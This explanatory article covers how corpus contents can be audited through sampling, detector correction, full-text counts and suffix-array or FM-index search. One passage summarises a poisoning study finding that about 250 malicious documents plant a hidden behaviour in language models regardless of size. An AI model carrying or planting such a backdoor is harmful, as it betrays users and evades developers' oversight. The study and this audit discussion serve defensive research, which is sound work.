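# Demonstrating the properties of web-scale and synthetic training data

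## What does it mean to show something about a training corpus?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it by running a body of text, the training corpus, through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens, most of them scraped from the web and a growing share written by other models.

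A web-scale corpus is too large for anyone to read. Reading six trillion tokens at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take more than thirty thousand years. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, call even fully open training data "all but inscrutable" at this scale. Yet people often make claims about what a corpus contains. A developer may state that its data contain no exam questions, or a newspaper may state that the data contain its articles. The evidence for such claims is nearly always indirect (a sample, a search, a record, a statistical test on the finished model). How much it can show depends on how the corpus was made, what exactly the claim is, and what the person making it can access.

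### How a corpus is made

Most of the text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. The main public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archives anyone may download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks and totaling 360 tebibytes uncompressed. Of the addresses, 0.7 billion were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the rest before, so combining several years of crawls produces many copies of the same page.

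The later steps are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 104 crawls holding 252.6 billion documents. They first extracted the text by stripping each saved page of its code and layout. Extraction programs differ, so two developers who start from identical pages can end up with different words. Olmo 3's data was extracted with Resiliparse, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, favours Trafilatura on the grounds that it removes more menu text.

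Filtering rules then removed pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a classifier (a small model that sorts texts into classes) did not identify as English. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Deduplication removed even more. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents. MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of documents to find near-copies, reduced that to 9.8 billion. A final pass searched within documents for strings of 500 bytes or more that also occurred elsewhere, and removed 14% of the remaining text. This pass catches repetition that no one reading single pages would notice. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu of month names that recurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

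The order of these steps affects what a document count means. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus that was deduplicated first, which reduced 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion unique ones. A blacklist of web addresses then cut that to 39.1 billion. This count is close to Olmo 3's 38.8 billion, but the two come from different stages of processing. The Olmo 3 set had passed all the rules and was still two-thirds exact copies, while the CuraWeb set had no exact copies but had passed little more than a language check and the blacklist.

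The cleaned web pages then joined scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias in a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens. To decide how much of each source the model would see, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted result. Within each web topic, they favoured the pages that a quality classifier ranked highest and repeated the very best up to seven times. The resulting dataset, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, with 76% of it from Common Crawl. At four bytes a token, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its size as 23.7 terabytes.

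Even the token count needs qualification. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses Dolma 3 Mix with a different tokenizer, reports 6.35 trillion tokens for it. *SwaFlow* also notes that the published web files mark repeated passages for removal without stating how to remove them, so the team left these passages in, affecting 14.3% of the documents. Ettinger and colleagues describe the mixes they released as reconstructions of what their training runs sampled. A claim about the corpus could therefore refer to at least two things, the files anyone can download or the sequence of tokens the model processed in training. A proof about one applies to the other only if something links the two.

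Dolma 3 Mix was used for pretraining, the first stage, which took over 90% of the computing. Mid-training comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training comes last and turns a text predictor into an assistant. It uses example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Olmo 3's post-training data come to some 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, so part of the text it trains on does not exist until the run produces it.

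Synthetic data, text that a model wrote or rewrote, can enter at any stage of training. Olmo 3's developers deliberately add it only after pretraining, though the web pages used earlier may already contain some. Sources labelled synthetic make up about 57% of the mid-training mix, and post-training adds long chains of reasoning written by other models. Other developers start earlier. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data firm generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens are web pages that a model rephrased, for instance as questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus with no directly scraped text, and shows that 50,000 Wikipedia articles are enough to seed a workable corpus of this kind.

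### Five kinds of claim

Nearly every claim about a corpus is one of five kinds: that it contains some item, that it does not, that a certain share of it has some property, that the text came from a certain place, or that the data are good.

Presence is the easiest property of a training corpus to show. Finding one copy of a novel in the files proves that the corpus contains it, and no further searching can change that.

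The claim that a corpus contains no documents of a certain kind is about every document in it, so no single document can establish it. Suppose a reader checks a thousand random documents from Dolma 3 Mix and finds no bank statement. If one document in a million were a bank statement, the corpus would hold almost 4,000 of them, yet a sample of that size would still include none 99.9% of the time. Showing absence therefore requires either a complete search or an argument that no such documents are there.

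A complete search has to cover all the text and recognise the item in whatever form it takes, and both are hard. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built a full-text index for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, that covered 8.6 trillion of its 15.2 trillion training tokens. A match in that index proves that an item is in the training data, but finding no match doesn't rule out its presence in the other 6.6 trillion tokens. At the Allen Institute, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program to find and delete test questions from their mid-training data. Because of a preprocessing fault, the first version failed to recognise SQuAD v2, a well-known reading-comprehension test. They also concentrated on mid-training and the stage after it, so finding no test questions there would not show that the six trillion tokens of pretraining data were free of them.

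The alternative is to argue from how the data was made. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes practice questions that a model wrote using the training portions of public tests as seeds, and says that "Held-out test splits were not used for data generation." If this is true, test questions did not leak through the material given to the generating model. They could still have leaked from the model itself, which may have memorised some of them earlier and could reproduce them unprompted.

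A proportion depends on what is counted and what total it is a share of. Stack-Edu, a source of code, makes up about 1.5% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pool but 6.9% of those in the training mix, because the mix repeats it. Counting documents instead of tokens would give different percentages.

Claims of origin concern where a text came from, who wrote it and what licence covers it. The text alone seldom settles these questions, so the claims depend heavily on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Synthetic text has at least two origins. For example, one of Olmo 3's mid-training sources consists of Reddit discussions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions, so a full account has to name both the people who posted and the model that rewrote their posts.

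Quality is the least precise of the five because it depends on what the data are for, and "high-quality tokens" means almost nothing unless that purpose is stated. Those Reddit questions raised a small trial model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 22.4 to 21.2.

### Looking at the data, or at how people made them

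Support for any of these claims comes in two forms. The first, content-based assurance, is confidence that comes from examining the data themselves. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues sought this kind of assurance when they searched the indexed Apertus text for hydrogen cyanide, phosgene and fifteen other chemical terms to see whether it contained instructions for making weapons.

Process-based assurance is confidence that comes from how people collected, filtered and recorded the data. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents itself as a fully auditable training run, took about 450 billion tokens from four public sources and relied on the cleaning that the makers of those sources had already done. Confidence that its text is clean therefore depends on whether that earlier cleaning worked. A description of the process can also reveal faults without any inspection of the data. OPEN-1B's team did no deduplication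 of their own, and two of the four sources draw on the same web, so near-copies that appear in both stayed in. It is harder to say whether a sound process can ever replace inspection.

### Who can see what

A claim that takes a developer an afternoon to check may be out of reach for everybody else.

| Who | Holds | Can check directly | Has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Corpus, filtering code, training logs, weights | All five kinds of claim, as far as search and measurement allow | Datasets and models taken over from others |
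| Auditor given the corpus | The files | Presence, absence and proportions in those files | That the model trained on these files and no others |
| Outsider with weights or token probabilities | The model | How predictable the model finds a given text | Any account of the rest of the corpus |
| Outsider with text output only | Answers to prompts | Whether the model reproduces a given text | The same, with weaker tests to fall back on |

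Auditing terms are used inconsistently for access to training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs only, "grey-box" for limited access to a model's internals and "white-box" for full access to the weights. They put training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and in their scheme an auditor cannot evaluate the data without it, even with full access to the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the pipeline as part of white-box access. A "white-box audit" may or may not include the corpus, so it is safer to ask which materials the auditor had.

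Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that more access to the model gives strictly more evidence, because anyone with the weights can compute token probabilities, and anyone with token probabilities can also see the output. Access to the corpus does not fit into this ordering. The same data can yield many different models, so an auditor with only the corpus cannot conclude much about how the model behaves. The finished model, in turn, reveals little about what its developers did. Outsiders can still try membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

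### Reading the numbers

An outsider with access to a model's token probabilities works mostly with log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The product is 0.01, and its natural logarithm is about −4.6. If another three-token text gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.1 and the log-likelihood is about −2.3. The second text has the higher log-likelihood, perhaps because it was in the training data or because it is just an ordinary sentence.

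Filters and tests make mistakes, so the share of documents a filter flags can differ from the share that have the property, which is called the prevalence. Imagine 10,000 documents of which 100 contain private information, a prevalence of 1%. A filter catches 90 of the 100, which is a true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) of 90%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless documents, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 2%. It therefore flags 288 documents, nearly three times the number that contain private information, and fewer than a third of those flags are correct. The same caution applies to reported removal rates. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9% of their PDFs with a privacy filter that began by running a language model on each first page, but the share with private information could be higher or lower. The number of misses also grows with the corpus. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall,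 a filter would leave almost four million documents with private information in a corpus of 3.87 billion.

The fourth term, AUC, is a measure of a scoring method that doesn't require fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs, the positive scores higher in five of them, and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A method with a respectable AUC can still have a poor TPR at the very low FPR one would want before accusing anybody.

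A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were nothing to find. Suppose a novelist writes two versions of each of ten passages, tosses a coin for each passage to choose which version to publish, and keeps the others private. A model later gives the published version the higher log-likelihood for nine of the ten passages. If the model was not trained on the book, each comparison is a fair coin toss, and the published version would score higher at least nine times with probability 11 in 1,024, or about 0.011. This p-value is not the probability that the model was not trained on the book, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

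The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the model never saw the book. Choosing it is partly a legal decision. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a presumption in court, because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a developer complied, the developer gains nothing by handing over evidence. Reversing the presumption would give the developer a reason to disclose it. But a developer accused of using a book would then have to prove that the book was absent from trillions of tokens.

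## What can counting and sampling show about billions of documents?

Reading a random sample is the easiest way to estimate what share of a corpus has some property. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 documents uniformly at random and 240 of them are advertisements. Advertisements then probably make up between 21% and 27% of the corpus. That range depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the corpus size, so 1,000 documents are about as informative about a corpus of ten billion as about one of ten million.

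Common things show up reliably even in a small sample of a corpus. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) extracted the most frequent character strings from 0.25% of a corpus and from the full corpus, then sorted each set into categories such as gambling and pornography. The category shares from the sample were off by about 4% in relative terms, so a true share of 10% would typically come out near 9.6% or 10.4%. Using the sample was 148 times faster, but it yielded only 77% of the strings that the full corpus did. The missing strings were presumably the rarer ones.

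### When a sample finds nothing

Auditors often sample a corpus hoping to find no documents with a given property. If a random sample of n documents contains none, the share of the corpus with that property is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share p of the corpus has the property, the sample misses all of those documents with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

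If a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the corpus is bad. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that still allows 10 million bad ones. Finding none in a sample ten times as large lowers the limit only to one million.

By the same rule, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of k documents has to examine about 3/k of the corpus, whatever its size. For 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion, that is 1.2%, or 120 million documents, which would take one person 228 years of nonstop reading at a minute each.

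The number 250 comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size they tested. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The biggest training set had 260 billion tokens, so it is an extrapolation to say that 250 would also suffice among 10 billion documents. If it does hold, a bound on the share of bad documents is the wrong kind of assurance against this attack, because the share an attacker needs shrinks as corpora grow, while the 3/n bound stays the same for a given sample size.

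*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan of more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, found one example of a kind of machine-generated nonsense page that website owners use to trap crawlers. The 3/k shortcut doesn't work for numbers this low, because a sample has to cover 95% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of including one particular page.

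A computer can read far more than a person. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention an earlier audit that covered 1% of Common Crawl. A random 1% of a corpus has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 harmful documents. They argue that such samples suit exploration, but that guarantees need full coverage. A program also has to recognise a harmful document once it is in the sample. Suppose it checks 120 million documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. It would flag 120,000 harmless documents along with the three or so harmful ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

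### Sampling within groups

A plain random sample may contain too few documents from a small part of the corpus for an auditor to draw conclusions about that part. Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by each group's true size.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this design to estimate how much of the web contains text that AI wrote or edited. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They sorted web domains into six strata by how well connected each was to other well-connected domains. The top stratum has only a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 2.7% of the eligible pages, so a simple random sample of 10,000 pages would include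 about 270 pages from it. They took every domain in that stratum and a random selection from the others, then drew random pages from each selected domain.

An accurate estimate for the whole web depends on weighting each stratum by its size. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top stratum and 27.5% in the least connected one. Suppose the figure for all pages outside the top stratum was 24%, and an auditor sampled 5,000 pages from each side. Pooling the samples without weights would give 17.8%. Weighting them by their true shares of the web, 2.7% and 97.3%, gives 23.7%, which is close to the team's estimate for the whole web (22.9% to 24.4%). All of these percentages are for Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of main text. A developer's filters would change the mix, so the share of AI text in a given training corpus may not be 24%.

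Stratification helps only if the auditor already knows which group each document belongs to and the property varies between groups. Web addresses and crawl dates are often good enough for defining the groups. There may be no useful grouping for malicious documents, because an attacker has good reason to spread them across ordinary sites.

A random sample supports conclusions only about the collection it came from. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. The largest defect was a content farm, a mass of machine-generated pages on free hosting services, which accounted for 5.32% of the documents. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages, so the farm is easy to find by sampling. But it was almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of the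 documents from one crawl in early 2023. An auditor who sampled a single crawl could have concluded that the problem was negligible or overwhelming, depending on the crawl's date.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

At this scale, a program usually classifies each document as having the property or not. Its sensitivity is its true-positive rate, and its specificity is one minus its false-positive rate. An auditor who knows both can use the share of documents flagged, q, to calculate the true share with the property, p.

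The flagged share is the sum of true and false positives:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 and standard in epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade other models' answers.

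Suppose a program flags 1.2% of a corpus, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The estimated true share is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.22%, so about 17% of the flags are correct. If the specificity is really 98.8%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. The table repeats the calculation for a corpus of 10 billion documents, changing only the specificity.

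| Specificity | Estimated true share | Documents in 10 billion | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.22% | 22 million | 17% |
| 99.5% | 0.78% | 78 million | 59% |
| 99.9% | 1.22% | 122 million | 92% |

So the answer depends on knowing the specificity to about a tenth of a percentage point. Measuring a specificity near 99% that precisely takes roughly 38,000 hand-checked negatives, and auditors usually have far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers, had 94 negatives to calibrate it on. The classifier got 91 right, for a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 91% to 99%. Whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gives a negative share and the paper sets the estimate to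 zero, so a zero produced this way is not evidence that there are no similar pairs.

Correcting for a detector's errors hardly changes the estimate when a property is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-ons for AI agents, flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable and corrected this to 26.5%, even though its detector's specificity was only 94.2%.

At a prevalence near one in a thousand, the correction can become meaningless. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, therefore applies the correction only to reports that the classifier had already flagged, where real cases are far more common. An auditor could do the same with a corpus by running a crude filter, then checking and correcting within the documents it catches. The estimate would then exclude anything the filter misses, so the filter's recall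 would have to be estimated separately.

A detector can also miss so many cases that its count can't be corrected. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's conversations flagged nothing in one dataset, and no formula can recover a prevalence from zero flags. Even when there are some flags, the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable if that denominator is small. For example, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points.

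All of this assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the corpus as on the documents used to calibrate it, which is often false. One of the AI-text detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only for English pages. They estimated error rates separately by language, and let the false-positive rate also vary with the type of domain and the length of the text. They measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when very few pages can have contained AI text. This method isn't available for most properties, such as the presence of phone numbers, which have never been rare on the web.

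The Chinese audit's headline figures have no such correction. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 open corpora and found that "polluted" strings made up between 0.5% and 83% of the total. The model that assigned the categories was right 97.3% of the time on its test set. Such errors are far too rare to explain an 83% share, but five of the corpora had shares under 1%, and the differences between those may be mostly noise. They also report that, among recurring strings with at least three Chinese characters in their 2026 Chinese Common Crawl snapshot, 69% are adult content. The share of pages could be quite different.

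### Counting the whole corpus

A program that reads every document avoids sampling error. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, did this for ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, had exactly the same text as another document in the corpus. The same was true of LAION-2B-en, a collection of English image captions, where 1.25 billion captions fell into 342 million groups of identical texts. Keeping one caption from each group would remove about 39% of the collection, rather than half.

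Full counts can also reveal oddities that nobody was looking for. Elazar and colleagues plotted document lengths in the Pile, a widely used English corpus, and found that nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These came from a mathematics dataset whose documents were cut off at that length. C4, another web corpus, had no exact duplicates, but spikes in its length plot revealed clusters of pages generated from templates, including one from a reverse phone lookup site with a different number on each page.

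Things that need interpretation are harder to count. Elazar and colleagues used text patterns to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 matches by hand for each type in each corpus. In mC4-en, the English part of a large multilingual corpus, they estimated that there were 4 billion phone numbers, and 66 of the 100 matches they checked were real. With a sample of 100, that rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which makes the estimated total uncertain by about a seventh. Checking matches also cannot show how many phone numbers the patterns missed.

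That gap can be very large. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports a new audit of the Pile with different detectors, checked against a stratified sample of 1,750 detections.

| Personal data in the Pile | Elazar and colleagues | *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.8 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 4 million | 4.4 million |
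| Phone numbers | 38 million | 0.28 million |

The two audits roughly agree on email and IP addresses but differ more than a hundredfold on phone numbers. The later one had 1.28 million raw phone-number detections and estimated that only about a fifth were real. Different detection patterns probably explain much of the gap. Although both audits processed the entire corpus, neither measured recall, so these figures don't show which is more accurate.

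The Slovak audit shows the same distinction on a smaller scale. Šuppa and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only tools and asked it to find defects and write each one up as a rule that a program could apply to every document. The rule for the content farm selects all pages from two free hosting services and matches 1,408,437 documents. That count is exact, but the share of those pages that are defective is an estimate. A native speaker judged 19 of them without being told where they came from and called 74% defective, with an interval from 51% to 88%. Applied to the whole farm, that interval gives between 720,000 and 1.24 million defective pages. The labels did not support one of the agent's seven findings, a supposed farm of machine-translated text, because the speaker judged only one of its 14 labelled documents defective. The team kept that rule in the published set, marked as unconfirmed.

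For comparison, the speaker judged 25 documents drawn at random from the rest of the audit's corpus and found two defective, or 8%, with a confidence interval that extends to 25%. The six rules that the labels supported were good at finding particular defects, but the audit does not show how many other defective documents there are.

### Scaling up from a subset

The most careful extrapolation from a sample comes from a study of image data. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, gathered through Common Crawl and released as a list of links. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million entries, for personal data.

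To find résumés, the researchers ran text recognition on the images and searched the text for words such as "curriculum vitae". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing the illegible and obviously fake ones left 805. They then looked for the people online and kept the 168 résumés with at least three details that matched a public profile or news article. Since the subset was a thousandth of CommonPool, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images.

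This count is a lower bound, as the paper says, because the keywords were English, the text recognition missed some words, and many real people have no public profile. It counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

Researchers used Amazon's face detector to test CommonPool's privacy protection, a program that finds faces so that the download script can blur them. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's detector found at least one face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's program had found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854, while 357 showed drawings and 234 had no face. Scaling the confirmed count to the whole dataset gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with faces that the program missed. Most of those faces were very small, so the number of recognisable people is lower.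 The estimate excludes faces that both detectors missed.

CommonPool's makers drew the subset at random, but 21.4% of its image links had stopped working by April 2025, so nobody can check what those images showed. Hong and colleagues also caution that the duplicates in the subset may not represent the whole dataset, especially for rare content.

They also found credit cards, passports and driving licences, but mostly did not estimate how many the full collection held, which seems right. If a 0.1% sample contained a single image of some kind, the full collection could hold anywhere from about 25 to 5,600 such images. One verified passport proves that the collection contains passports, which may be all that a legal argument needs.

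An earlier investigation of LAION-5B did not use a random sample. LAION-5B is a similar collection of about 5 billion images and captions, used to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material. The investigators used hashing, which compares compact fingerprints of files with those of images already known to be illegal. They found more than 3,000 suspected images and confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*.

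A thousand child sexual abuse images among the 5 billion in LAION-5B is about one in five million. An auditor would have had to draw some 15 million images at random for a 95% chance of finding one, so a targeted search was the only practical way to establish that the material was there. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) concluded that thousands more probably remained undiscovered. That may well be true, but the search can't support an estimate of the total, because fingerprints match only known images, the investigators evaluated only a subset of the files, and nobody knows how the images they covered compare with the rest.

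The dataset's makers took it down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. They had removed the links to the detected material, but this doesn't show how much similar material went undetected.

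## What does searching the whole corpus prove?

Random samples usually miss rare items, and rereading trillions of tokens for every question takes too long. An index avoids both problems. A program reads the whole corpus once and records where everything is, and can then find any phrase in a fraction of a second.

### How exact search works

The most common index for this purpose is a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Take the ten-word text "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat":

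| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | and the dog sat |
| 2 | 2 | cat sat on the mat… |
| 3 | 9 | dog sat |
| 4 | 6 | mat and the dog sat |
| 5 | 4 | on the mat and… |
| 6 | 10 | sat |
| 7 | 3 | sat on the mat… |
| 8 | 1 | the cat sat on… |
| 9 | 8 | the dog sat |
| 10 | 5 | the mat and the… |

The array is only the middle column. To find "the dog", a program starts halfway down, at "on the mat". "The dog" comes later in the alphabet, so the program discards the first five entries and checks the eighth, "the cat". "The dog" comes after that too, so the program checks the ninth entry, which matches. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count "the" by finding its first and last entries, the eighth and the tenth. The program can also use the list to check that a phrase is absent. "The fox" would be between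 the ninth and tenth entries, but nothing is there, so the text doesn't contain it.

Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. Each token takes two bytes for the text and five for its place in the list. Indexing the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama took about two days on one 128-processor machine. Counting a phrase's occurrences then takes under 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is a thousand tokens long.

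### A smaller, slower index

A suffix array built on raw text needs a five-byte pointer for every byte, so together with the text it takes up about six times as much space as the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, got this down to 0.44 times with an FM-index, a structure that biologists use for searching genomes. It relies on the character that comes before each entry in the sorted list. For the text "banana", leaving out an end marker, these are:

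| Sorted ending | Character before it |
|---|---|
| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | none |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

A program searches for "ana" backwards, starting from the last letter. Three endings begin with "a", and the characters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. Two endings begin with "na", and each has an a before it, so "ana" occurs twice.

The index stores a compressed copy of the right-hand column and only one in 32 of the suffix array's pointers. It doesn't need a separate copy of the text, because a program can rebuild any passage from the column, one character at a time. Searching is slower as a result, but this design let Xu and colleagues index 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. On DCLM-baseline, 16.7 terabytes of text filtered from Common Crawl, counting a ten-character string takes 0.4 seconds and counting a 1,000-character string takes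 25 seconds. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

The sixfold figure overstates the saving over infini-gram itself, which indexes tokens instead of bytes. The *Python Package* page for infini-gram lists a 33-tebibyte index of the same 2.9 billion DCLM documents, which is 2.2 times the size of the text. The FM-index of those documents is 7.5 terabytes, about a fifth of the size of infini-gram's index.

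### Tracing a model's output

OLMoTrace looks up a model's response in a suffix array of its training data and finds every stretch that occurs there word for word, keeping only those that aren't part of a longer match. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, built it for the OLMo models that preceded Olmo 3, the largest of which was trained on 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. One lookup for each starting point in the response is enough, because the entry with the longest match is always next to where the searched text would go in the sorted list. In the toy text, "the dog ran" would go just before "the dog sat", which shares its first two words, and no other entry can share more.

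OLMoTrace then keeps the matches that are long or made of rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and response. This takes 4.5 seconds for an average response.

An OLMoTrace match shows that a document contains the same words as the output, but not that the document led the model to write them, and Liu and colleagues warn against that inference. Ettinger and colleagues advertise "full traceability back to training data" for Olmo 3, which has the same tool, but this claim is too strong if it means tracing an answer to its cause. OLMoTrace compares texts and never examines the model's weights. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the program shows a random ten, and the model might have written the same phrase without any of them. One published example is a line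 of arithmetic that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line appears verbatim in the post-training data, but a model that can do the calculation could write it without having seen it. Documents that made the same point in other words may have had more influence, and OLMoTrace would not find them.

Training the model again without the document would test cause directly, but it is far too expensive. Liu and colleagues say that influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect from the model's gradients, are also impractical for trillions of tokens.

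Matches can come from documents on different subjects. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from working with trauma victims. Part of the answer, "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety", matched a document about nicotine and caffeine. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments, 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in its decisions. Decisions are probably much shorter, which would explain part of the gap, but matches like these can't explain why the model decided as it did.

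OLMoTrace can also fail to find a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many documents share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

### Searching beyond the exact words

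An exact search can miss most of what a person is looking for because of one letter. "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that finds both. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The program lists words similar to the first word of the query, extends each with words similar to the second, and drops any combination that doesn't occur in the corpus before going on to the third. Without that pruning, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the length of the query. The program also finds matches with added or missing words.

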